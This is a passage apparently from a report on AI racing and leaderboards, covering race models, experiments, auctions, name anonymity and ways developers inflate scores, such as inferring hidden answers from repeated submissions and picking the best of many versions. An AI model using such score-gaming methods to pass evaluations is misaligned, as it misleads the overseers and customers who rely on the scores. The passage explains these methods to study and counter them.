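Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union had a narrow lead in space. The United States revived a delayed programme and launched its own satellite within four months.

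These cases fit the model but don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one example for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap, and they knew how each race had turned out. The cases mostly show states speeding up, with little evidence about which safety work the states dropped.

The missile race does show that hiding the standings doesn't stop competitors from believing they are behind. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Without a reliable ranking, an AI company would have to depend on rumours and its rivals' claims, and it might rush to match a model that doesn't exist. An accurate leaderboard would correct this mistake.

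It is less clear that a competitor who really is far behind will be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states use a technology before learning to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A company that expects to go out of business if it loses may therefore take more risks as it falls further behind.

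### Playing the race for money

Experiments can test whether people behave as such models predict. The best known experiment on an AI race builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, developers race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that have done well. An unsafe developer works *v* times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*.

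Suppose the prize for finishing first is much larger than any income along the way. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives *v* times as fast, and its winner keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better by being unsafe only if *v*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

An unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe rival, so unsafe development spreads at higher risks too, as long as

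$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these limits are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, cutting corners is best for the developers as a group, and above 78%, corner-cutting dies out. Between the two, they would all do better by being safe, but corner-cutting spreads anyway.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, turned this model into a game. Its main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and in every round chose Safe, which moved it forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Every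 player also earned a few points each round, with more for choosing Unsafe.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each maximum falls in a different zone of Han and colleagues' model.

Even with the 90% maximum, players had good reasons to cut a few corners. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe will tie and earn 59 points. A player who plays Unsafe once will win by half a step and earn 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of about 99 points. Losers never suffered setbacks, so playing Unsafe was dangerous for a player who was behind only if it helped them catch up.

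Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose it 56% of the time. Domingos and Han also expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their choices in the race, but it didn't.

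The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Lower risk may explain this, but the groups also played on different dates and came from different populations. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices between the groups wasn't statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and other personal traits.

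### Copying a rival, or catching up?

After the predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data by estimating how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with the rival's last move and the player's position. A positive coefficient means Unsafe became more likely.

| Model | Rival's last move was Unsafe | Player was one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Without interactions | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
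| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With interactions and the player's first move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The rival's last move has the clearest effect. When the player's own last move was Safe and the gap between the players was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607, 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.3 to 2.7). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The preregistered model, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others throughout the race, gives an odds ratio of only 1.3. Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs and not from reactions to the latest move.

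The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. A player one full step behind has about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe as a player who is level (coefficient −0.296), but only after a round in which both played Safe. If the player had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, adding the interaction terms gives a coefficient of +0.17, which means players in front were more likely to choose Unsafe. The model without interactions shows no sign that falling behind matters. The finding has a p-value just under 0.05 in one of several models, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

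### Everyone could see the race

Every player in the experiment saw the rival's moves, earnings, risk and progress after each round. The results may show how people react to visible standings, but not how they would have played without them. Players who couldn't see their rival's moves would have had neither Safe nor Unsafe moves to copy.

Visibility could be valuable because it lets players respond to each other's choices. One strategy in Han and colleagues' model starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move, which requires seeing that move. If both players follow this strategy, they stay safe throughout the race, and neither can gain a lasting advantage by cheating, because the other responds in the next round. In Domingos and Han's version of the model, this strategy does best when the maximum risk is 90%.

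To measure the effect of visibility, researchers would have to hide the rival's progress from players in a randomly chosen half of the pairs. They would also need to vary separately whether players see each other's Safe and Unsafe choices, because a capability leaderboard shows a rival's progress but not how much testing it skipped.

Each setback in the experiment also affected only the player who took the risk, while an AI accident may harm people outside the race. A developer that cares only about its own profits will take more risks if others suffer the harm. But some players might be more careful if their choices could hurt a bystander, so it isn't clear whether adding this danger to the experiment would lead players to take more risks or fewer. Han and colleagues found that their model's conclusions stayed the same when a setback hit both competitors, but that case still leaves out harm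 to the public.

Companies also differ from online players with £2 at stake. They have lawyers, regulators and staff who may object to dropping a safety test, and they have far more to gain from winning.

### Risk-taking just behind the leaders

Professional sport provides evidence from experienced competitors with large rewards at stake. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter gets three attempts at each of two types of lift and announces a weight before every attempt. A heavier weight brings a better score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announced weight measures how much risk the lifter takes.

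A board shows the results throughout the competition, and the average lifter's best and worst ranks within one competition are 6.4 places apart. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day, so differences in ability between athletes don't affect the comparison.

Lifters took more risks as they fell from first place to sixth. In sixth place, they announced weights at least 1.8 kg heavier than they would have in first, a difference equal to half the average increase between attempts. This estimate corrects for the effect of earlier attempts on rank; a simpler comparison gives about 0.9 kg. Below sixth place, lifters took fewer risks, and from about seventeenth place they behaved much like leaders. This pattern matches the race models, in which competitors take risks when they have a real chance of catching up.

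The rewards for particular places also mattered. The top three lifters win medals, and lifters in fourth place announced about 0.24 kg more than those in third. This difference and the one between first and second were the two largest between neighbouring ranks. If a government bought AI only from the top three companies on a list, the company in fourth place might have the most reason to take risks.

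Lifters were at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to the pressure of leading. A company in first place might also make more mistakes, although its engineers work over months and don't depend on a single attempt in front of a crowd.

Everybody could see the standings, as in the AI race experiment, so the study measures the effect of rank and not the effect of publishing it. A failed lift also hurts only the lifter. The weightlifters chose an ambitious target within the rules, which is closer to trying a difficult new method than to skipping a safety test.

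Not all professionals show the same behaviour. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* used a natural experiment with professional teams that could see the result of the first stage before playing the second. It found no support for the theoretical predictions that teams behind would take more risks, since they had little to lose, and that leaders would try harder and might sabotage their rivals. The effect of rank on risk therefore seems to depend on the type of contest, and results from weightlifting may not carry over to companies.

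Sabotage is possible in any ranking because a competitor can move up by making a rival look worse. On a safety leaderboard, a company could pay researchers to find ways to break a rival's model. The public would benefit if the rival then fixed a real weakness, but not if the researchers released a working attack before the rival could respond.

### When the list ranks safety

In all these races, competitors move up by going faster or lifting more, whereas a safety leaderboard rewards safety. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a safety leaderboard, and their results on public information apply most directly to capability rankings. Publishing a safety ranking alongside a capability ranking leaves the capability gap as visible as before, but it gives developers something else to compete on.

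A small extension of the model with luck shows what this prize could do. Suppose two equally capable developers also compete for a reward *R*, which goes to whichever ranks higher for safety, whether or not a disaster follows. Let *d* measure how decisive a small difference in safety is for that ranking. The safety level in a close race then changes from 2/(*em*) to

$$s = \frac{2 + Rd}{em}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and an *m* of 8, the developers would choose a safety level of 0.25 without the ranking. If the safety ranking is equally decisive and its reward is a quarter of the value of winning the race, they choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%.

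This calculation assumes that the ranking measures actual safety. If developers can raise their scores by tuning for the test without slowing down, they will compete for the reward that way and the chance of disaster will stay at 75%. The calculation also assumes that the reward is substantial. A reward worth 1% of the value of winning would raise the safety level only from 0.25 to 0.26.

Falling behind on a safety leaderboard gives a company no direct reason to release its model sooner. If an evaluator tests each model at launch, a company with a poor safety record may delay a release to improve its score. But a company that is behind on both safety and capability leaderboards may well put capability first if customers pay for performance and give little weight to safety.

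Developers can also see from a safety ranking how careful their rivals are, which a capability ranking does not show. Domingos and Han's players tended to play Unsafe after a rival did. If companies react the same way, low scores for most of them could make poor safety look normal, and a company might use its rivals' scores to justify cutting its own testing. A list that showed rivals keeping up their safety work would reassure a company that it could do the same without being the only one to slow down.

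## What changes when rivals' names or scores are hidden?

Rival developers who read a public ranking may react to a particular competitor or to the size of its lead. Buyers, regulators and journalists read it too, and they can reward or shame a company only if they know which one it is. Hiding names or scores may therefore make developers compete harder, but it may also leave them with less to gain from doing well.

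Most of the evidence on hiding information about rivals comes from auctions, because auctioneers have tried many ways of limiting what bidders see. In a procurement auction, suppliers compete to sell something to one buyer. The lowest bid usually wins, so a lower price means stronger competition.

### Ranks without prices

Buyers who ran online auctions in the 1990s usually showed every supplier all the bids. *A Laboratory Investigation of Rank Feedback in Procurement Auctions* (Elmaghraby, Katok and Santamaría, 2012) reports that buyers noticed domestic suppliers often stopped bidding early when they saw very low foreign bids. Many buyers switched to rank feedback, which shows a supplier only the rank of its own bid. A manager at Ariba, a large auction company, told the researchers that more than 70% of its auctions used rank feedback.

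Elmaghraby and colleagues tested rank feedback on Penn State University students, who competed in pairs as suppliers in 30 short auctions. Half were low-quality suppliers, with private costs between 0 and 100, and half were high-quality, with private costs between 100 and 200. The buyer valued the extra quality at 100, so it subtracted 100 from a high-quality supplier's bid before choosing the winner. Some students saw their rival's bids, some saw only ranks, and others each submitted a single sealed bid.

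In theory, suppliers who care only about their average profit will produce nearly the same price in all three cases.

| What suppliers saw | Predicted price | Observed price |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's bids | 67.60 | 67.11 |
| Ranks only | 69.04 | 58.73 |
| Nothing (sealed bids) | 68.26 | 57.49 |

Showing ranks instead of bids lowered the price by about 12%, partly because the ranks ignored quality, so suppliers often couldn't tell whether they were winning. Suppose a low-quality supplier bids 50 and a high-quality rival bids 110. The low-quality supplier ranks first but is losing, because the buyer adjusts for quality and treats the rival's bid as 10. When suppliers of different quality competed, they had to guess how low to bid, as in a sealed-bid auction. In theory, a low-quality supplier with a cost of 40 should then bid 70. People in sealed-bid experiments tend to bid lower, perhaps because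 they dislike risk or expect to regret a narrow loss.

When two suppliers of the same quality competed, prices were also lower with ranks only (63.68) than with visible bids (69.47), even though ranking first meant winning in that case. Elmaghraby and colleagues attribute this to impatience. Suppliers who could see the rival's bid lowered their own by an average of 6.35 at a time, while those who saw only ranks lowered theirs by 12.61 and risked bidding much lower than necessary.

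In another version of the experiment, which comes closer to hiding a rival's identity, suppliers saw only ranks and didn't know whether their rival was high-quality or low-quality. Prices hardly changed, but only four groups of eight students played this version, so it could have missed a modest effect. Haruvy and Katok, in *Increasing Revenue by Decreasing Information in Procurement Auctions*, also studied auctions in which suppliers could see prices. According to Elmaghraby and colleagues' summary, hiding the rival's quality in those auctions did make suppliers bid more competitively. They attribute this, too, to suppliers not knowing whether they were winning.

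### When followers can see how far ahead the leader is

In *Feedback and Competition in Procurement e-Auctions* (Klarnskou, Louis and Passtoors, 2024), 80 students at the University of Cyprus competed in groups of five in 40 auctions of just over a minute each. Unlike the Penn State students, who gained nothing by leaving an auction early, these students could quit at any time for a payment that started at 30 points and fell by one point every two seconds. Half the groups saw only their ranks, and the other half also saw the leading bid.

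The paper's simplified two-supplier model shows why the leading bid matters. Opening offers run from 0 to 1, and a lower offer suggests a lower cost. Suppose supplier B is in second place with an offer of 0.45. B earns 0.25 if it quits. If it stays in, it earns 1 if it turns out to have the lower cost and nothing otherwise.

- If B knows only that it is second, it has a 26% chance of having the lower cost, so it should stay.
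- If B sees that the leader opened at 0.1, the chance falls to 12%, and it should quit.
- If B sees that the leader opened at 0.4, the chance rises to 45%, and it should stay.

The students' behavior roughly matched this model. Students who saw the leading bid quit sooner and more often. Suppliers also made higher profits at the buyer's expense, mainly in auctions where the opening offers were far apart. Klarnskou and colleagues attribute this to a discouragement effect that rank feedback avoids.

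Seeing only ranks could be less discouraging for an AI developer at the bottom of a safety leaderboard than seeing scores that reveal a huge gap. But with ranks alone, the developer also wouldn't know whether it was close to its rivals or hopelessly behind.

It isn't clear that AI companies would respond like these suppliers. A supplier that loses a procurement auction never has to deliver at the price it bid, whereas a developer has already paid for its safety work by the time it learns its rank. In that respect AI development is more like an all-pay auction, and Goel and colleagues found no significant difference in all-pay auctions between showing exact bids and showing only who was ahead. Suppliers in these experiments also couldn't win by doing worse work. If rank feedback makes companies compete harder over capability, it may encourage racing.

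### What named bidders did to each other

Procurement experiments mostly hide prices. The best evidence on the effect of hiding names comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has auctioned licences to use parts of the US radio spectrum since 1994. Telephone companies bid for hundreds of regional licences at once, over many rounds. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2006), the US competition and consumer protection agency, the FCC generally published each bidder's name and its bid for every licence after each round.

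Some companies used this information to warn rivals off. In an auction that began in 1996, Mercury PCS put market code numbers in the last digits of its bids to warn a competitor, High Plains Wireless, that it would raise the price of a licence High Plains wanted unless High Plains stopped competing for one that Mercury wanted. The FCC fined Mercury and later ended the use of codes by making bidders choose from a menu of fixed amounts.

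Bidders who could see each other's names didn't need codes to send signals. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes an example from 2006. T-Mobile led the bidding for Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile retook the lead in Hawaii and bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading and T-Mobile had shown no interest. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again.

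Seeing a well-known rival's name could also reduce competition, even without any threat. In a March 2006 submission to the FCC, the U.S. Department of Justice described bidding for two similar blocks of spectrum in the auction that began in 1996. When AT&T was leading on one block, other companies were much more likely to bid for the other, even at prices up to 50% higher. They may have feared retaliation or assumed that AT&T could outspend them. A small AI company might likewise stop competing on a safety measure if it sees a much richer rival in first place, even when the gap in scores is small.

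The evidence that signalling lowered prices is mixed. Cramton and Schwartz, two economists who had advised the Department, found that prices were about the same in markets with and without signals. However, only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum. On average, these six paid 55% as much as other bidders for licences in the two similar blocks and 75% as much in a third. Successful threats could explain both findings, since a bidder that has scared off its rivals doesn't need to signal again. But the six may also have wanted licences that were cheaper for other reasons.

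### The move to anonymous bidding

In January 2006, the FCC proposed keeping bidders' names secret until the end of its next large auction. Its chairman, Kevin Martin, cited allegations of collusion in earlier auctions, according to Internet News' *FCC Turns Blind Eye to AWS Auction*. But under the final rules, the FCC would publish names if the companies that signed up were eligible to bid for at least three times as much spectrum as was on sale. The ratio came to 3.04, so the names stayed public.

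That small margin raised suspicion. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, citing a study by a researcher named Rose, pointed out that 11 of the companies had bid once or not at all. Without those 11, the ratio would have been 2.89, and the FCC would have hidden the names. Rose had no proof that larger companies had recruited the 11 companies.

The FCC first used anonymous bidding in early 2008, in an auction with 214 qualified bidders. After each round it published only the highest bid for each licence, and it revealed the bidders' names once bidding had closed.

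Bajari and Yeo searched the 2006 and 2008 auctions for likely retaliation. They looked for cases in which a company that had lost its lead on one licence bid within two rounds for another that its rival clearly wanted and it apparently didn't. Their strictest definition gave 38 cases in 2006 and 17 in 2008. Because the later auction drew more than twice as many bids, the rate fell more sharply, from 2.3 to 0.5 cases per thousand bids. Their loosest definition gave 317 cases in 2006 and 275 in 2008.

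Many of these cases may not have been retaliation. Companies in 2008 couldn't see who had outbid them, so most of that year's cases were probably coincidences or guesses. Some of the 2006 cases must have been coincidences too, which means the raw counts overstate how often companies punished each other.

Two other differences between the auctions are weaker evidence about the effects of anonymity. Bids more than 5% above the minimum, which can intimidate rivals, fell from 186 to 10. But for most licences, the FCC had also cut the number of possible bids from nine to one, which made such bids impossible. Winners paid more than twice as much for a comparable amount of spectrum in 2008, but signals at these frequencies travelled further and passed through walls better. Bajari and Yeo concluded that the new rules probably made collusion harder, but said they couldn't rule out other explanations.

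### What bidders learn from a name

Critics of anonymity argued that bidders' names are useful information. An experienced company may know better than a newcomer what a licence is worth, so the newcomer can revise its own estimate when it sees that company bidding. Paul Milgrom and Gregory Rosston, two Stanford economists, acknowledged this benefit but warned that knowing names also makes it easier for bidders to coordinate. MetroPCS, a smaller mobile company, said that small firms used the names of other bidders to reassure their lenders. Several companies also wanted to know which technology the holders of neighbouring licences would use, because it could affect interference and roaming.

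The Department of Justice replied that the leader in one round might not win, and that companies hadn't chosen their technology yet anyway. The FCC pointed to its record of past sales as a guide to the value of licences, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. Bidders would also still see how many bids each licence attracted. These replies depend on the market being mature, and newcomers to the first auctions had much less information.

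AI developers can also learn from seeing rivals' names. From an anonymous high score on a safety test, competitors can learn only that somebody has found a better method. If the company is named, they can read its technical reports, study its released model or try to hire its engineers. This learning could raise safety across the industry. It has no close parallel in the spectrum auctions, where a bidder who learns that a licence is valuable just pays more for it.

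The FCC and publishers of AI leaderboards also want different things from competition. The FCC wanted companies to bid as hard as possible, so any truce between them was a failure. But a truce among AI companies over release dates could make AI development safer. If several companies are each willing to keep testing as long as the others do, they need to know which one has stopped. Showing names can help them keep testing, but it can also help them agree to neglect the same safety problem.

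### Different names on the same scoreboard

A name can also affect whether people see a score as relevant to them. *The Role of the Gender Composition of Performance Feedback on Peers* (Katona and Lovász, 2021) tested this with 1,140 people who clicked on an advertisement for an online game. Players had two minutes to find and click on matching shapes, and could play as often as they liked. Each player saw a scoreboard with three first names and scores.

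Katona and Lovász randomly assigned each player to one of eight scoreboards. Four showed average scores, from 45 to 55, and four showed high scores, from 73 to 87. Within each set of four, the number of women's names ranged from zero to three. The scores stayed the same when the names changed, so a score of 78 appeared beside "Adam" on one scoreboard and "Victoria" on another.

Among women who saw high scores, those whose scoreboard included at least one woman's name achieved a best score 5.4 to 8.1 points higher than those who saw only men's names, a difference equal to 17% to 25% of the average baseline score of 32. When the scores shown were average, women who saw three women's names played about 0.6 fewer games than those who saw only men's names. Men showed no significant response to the names.

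These results are tentative because Katona and Lovász compared many combinations of names and scores, which makes a few significant results likely by chance. When they compared women's and men's responses directly, most differences were not significant. All the players saw names of some kind, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a publisher removes them. The scoreboard also listed earlier players, not rivals for a prize.

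If the effect is real, it may occur because people judge what they can achieve from the results of others like them. A developer with 50 employees may dismiss a high safety score from a company with thousands, but take the same score seriously from a company its own size. A publisher that hid the names could still help developers identify similar rivals by showing each one's size or whether its models are open.

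### Code names on an AI leaderboard

AI evaluators sometimes hide names too. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* ranks 22 models by how often people got them to misbehave, mostly in a contest held in spring 2025. Fifteen models are listed by name and seven under code names such as "Model Orion" and "Model Spica". The leaderboard doesn't show who developed those seven or whether they all come from one company.

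Mixing real names and code names treats developers unequally. Attackers succeeded in 4.13% of their conversations with xAI's Grok 2, which ranked 15th, and 4.62% of those with the code-named Model Orion, which ranked 18th. A customer can use the ranking to avoid Grok 2, but can't avoid Orion without knowing what it is. All seven code-named models ranked between 9th and 18th, so the models with the best and worst results appeared under their real names.

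Code names work less well when there are few developers. In a ranking of four unnamed companies, each company knows its own position, which leaves six ways to match its three rivals to the other places. If it can identify one rival, only two ways remain. If the test is public, a company can identify its rivals by running the test on their released models and looking for matching scores. A held-out test makes this much harder, and so does a contest like Gray Swan's, since a company can't easily reproduce thousands of human attacks. Publishing ranks without scores would also reveal less.

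Rival developers know more about each other than outsiders do, so they may be able to identify an anonymous company when its customers can't. The company would then avoid public embarrassment over a poor result, but its rivals could still react to its position. A company with a good result would lose the public credit that might have offset the cost of its safety work. In the earlier example of two equally matched developers, hiding the names would remove the entire gain from the safety ranking if the reward for ranking well came only from customers.

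Organisers can still reward entrants whose real names the public doesn't know. The people who attacked the models in Gray Swan's contest competed under usernames, and the ten best got faster access to job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A government could ask an evaluator for developers' names in confidence and buy only from those with good results. But without the names, private customers and journalists couldn't put pressure on the developers with poor results.

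The FCC hid bidders' names from rivals during the auction and revealed them to everyone afterwards. A publisher of AI rankings would have to set its own date for revealing names, such as three months after each test. Until then, customers would choose between models without knowing how each had scored. A developer could also test several versions under code names during the delay and put its own name only on the best.

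## How can a developer climb a leaderboard without building a better model?

A held-out test prevents developers from training on the test items, but they can still raise their scores by publishing only the best of many versions, working out hidden answers from the scores of repeated submissions, training on the same kind of task or choosing favourable test conditions.

Publishing a ranking may cause these practices, or it may only give developers who already use them more reason to continue. The difference matters to a publisher deciding whether to hide a ranking, because hiding it would prevent only the tuning that the ranking caused.

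### Working out hidden answers from scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described how contestants who know nothing about a subject can still raise their score on a hidden test. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions and the leaderboard reports the percentage of correct answers. The contestant then does the following:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
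3. Answer each question with the majority vote of those sets.

An invented example with five questions shows why this works.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Random set A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 60% |
| Random set B | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 60% |
| Random set C | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 60% |
| Random set D (dropped) | no | yes | no | yes | no | 40% |
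| Majority of A, B and C | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 80% |

Sets A, B and C are each right slightly more often than wrong. Their mistakes fall mostly on different questions, so the vote corrects most of them.

Random answers to a longer test score much closer to 50%, so the attack needs more submissions. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. On 4,000 questions, a random set usually scores within 0.8 percentage points of 50%. By a standard approximation, 200 random sets should be enough to raise the public score to about 55%, and 1,000 sets to about 61%. The majority vote still scores about 50% on the other 8,000 questions, so the whole gain comes from tuning to the 4,000 public ones.

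Developers can tune a model to a leaderboard's test without intending to cheat. If they keep every change that raises the score and drop every change that lowers it, some of the changes they keep will have helped only by luck on those particular test items.

A Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, shows a deliberate version. Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, report that one entrant wrote a script that submitted five slightly altered entries a day, the most Kaggle allowed. He led the public leaderboard at the end but came seventh on the hidden items. (*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) puts him eighth.)

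The entrant tuned to the public ranking even though the hidden items decided the contest, which suggests that a visible ranking can lead people to tune to it even when no prize depends on it. However, his script needed only his own score, so it would have worked just as well if Kaggle had sent him that score privately.

### A leaderboard that reveals less

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release less information. Under their Ladder rule, the leaderboard shows a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is one percentage point and a team's displayed score is 70%, a new submission that scores 70.5% will still be shown as 70%.

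- The next submission scores 70.6%, and the leaderboard still shows 70%.
- The one after that scores 71.4%, so the leaderboard shows 71%, rounded to the nearest point.
- A third scores 71.8%, and the leaderboard still shows 71%.

The team can't tell whether its 70.6% submission was slightly better than its previous best or much worse. The attack fails because it depends on knowing which random sets scored just above 50%. A random set must beat 51% to replace a displayed score of 50%, and on a test with 4,000 questions it has about a 10% chance of doing so. Its chance of beating 52% is about 0.6%, and of beating 53% less than one in 10,000, so the attacker soon stops learning anything, however many sets they submit.

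In the worst case, the error in Kaggle's public scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions double it. Under the Ladder rule, the error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

The rule seems to do honest contestants little harm. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality with a version of the Ladder that uses a statistical test to set the margin. Only a few of the top ten submissions changed places, and the differences between the two leaderboards weren't statistically significant.

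*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder still allows severe overfitting when the test has few items. This matters for safety evaluations, which may have only a few hundred. The paper also points out that contestants might deliberately inflate their public scores to discourage others from making a final submission. Displaying scores publicly would therefore give contestants a reason to tune to the leaderboard even if it awards no prize.

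### Why Kaggle's public scores mostly hold up

The attack shows what contestants could do, but most Kaggle contestants don't seem to gain much from tuning. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If contestants had tuned heavily to the public items, their scores would have dropped on the hidden ones.

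The average gap was within two percentage points in most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, and public scores were too low about as often as too high. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one hadn't split its items at random, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only a few people. Tuning should be worst among the leading submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, the gap there was about one percentage point at most.

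Lemus and Marshall found a correlation of 0.99 between public and final scores in their Kaggle data. A correlation this high does not rule out tuning among the top submissions. If scores range from 50% to 90%, a one-point gain from tuning barely affects the correlation, but it could change who comes first.

Research on image recognition suggests the same. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a study that retested models on new images after years of work on the same benchmark, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), however, warns that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, though some of its example contests were chosen because they had the largest gaps on the platform.

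Blum and Hardt suggest that the results are good partly because contestants effectively follow the Ladder rule when they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one.

Tuning is likely to be more common on an AI safety leaderboard than on Kaggle, for two reasons. First, Kaggle's contestants know that hidden items will decide the final ranking, so most have little to gain from tuning to the public ones. An AI developer has no such deterrent if the public score is the only one anybody sees. Second, AI tests can be much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 items to protect against this kind of overfitting. By 2024, ARC Prize, which runs abstract reasoning contests, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). ARC Prize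 acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### The arithmetic of picking the best version

Best-of-N selection can raise a score even if the developer changes nothing in response to the results. Suppose a developer tests *N* equally good versions of a model, and each score is the model's true quality plus some random noise. The expected value of the highest score is

$$E[\text{highest score}] = \mu + m_N \sigma$$

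Here μ is the true quality and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is normal, the multiplier $m_N$ depends only on the number of versions.

| Versions tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

A rough calculation supports the figure for ten versions. One score has a 93.3% chance of falling below a level 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all ten fall below it is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%, so the best of ten beats that level about half the time.

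Suppose every version of a developer's model has a true quality of 80, and noise in the test scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer tests ten versions, it can expect the best to score about 83.1. A rival that submits one version with a true quality of 82 can expect to score 82, and will rank below the weaker model about two-thirds of the time.

Real versions of a model also differ in quality, so part of the gain can be genuine. If their true scores and the noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score 4.4 points above the average version. Half of that advantage is luck and will disappear on a retest.

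### Meta's 27 versions

Some companies tested many versions privately on Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. Companies could withdraw versions without anyone else seeing their scores.

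Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard. To measure the benefit of private testing, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

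LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It noted that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, about 20 points either way. It added that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit several versions if the site had capacity.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena's side, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. It also argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping a company find its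 best version is part of a benchmark's job.

In LMArena's own simulation with identical models, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above implies that the noise had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so with only 1,000 votes the gain would be about 19 points.

These gains are small. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 11 points should win about 51.6% of their comparisons. But neighboring models on the list have very similar scores, so 11 points could still move a model up several places.

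### When the best version isn't the released one

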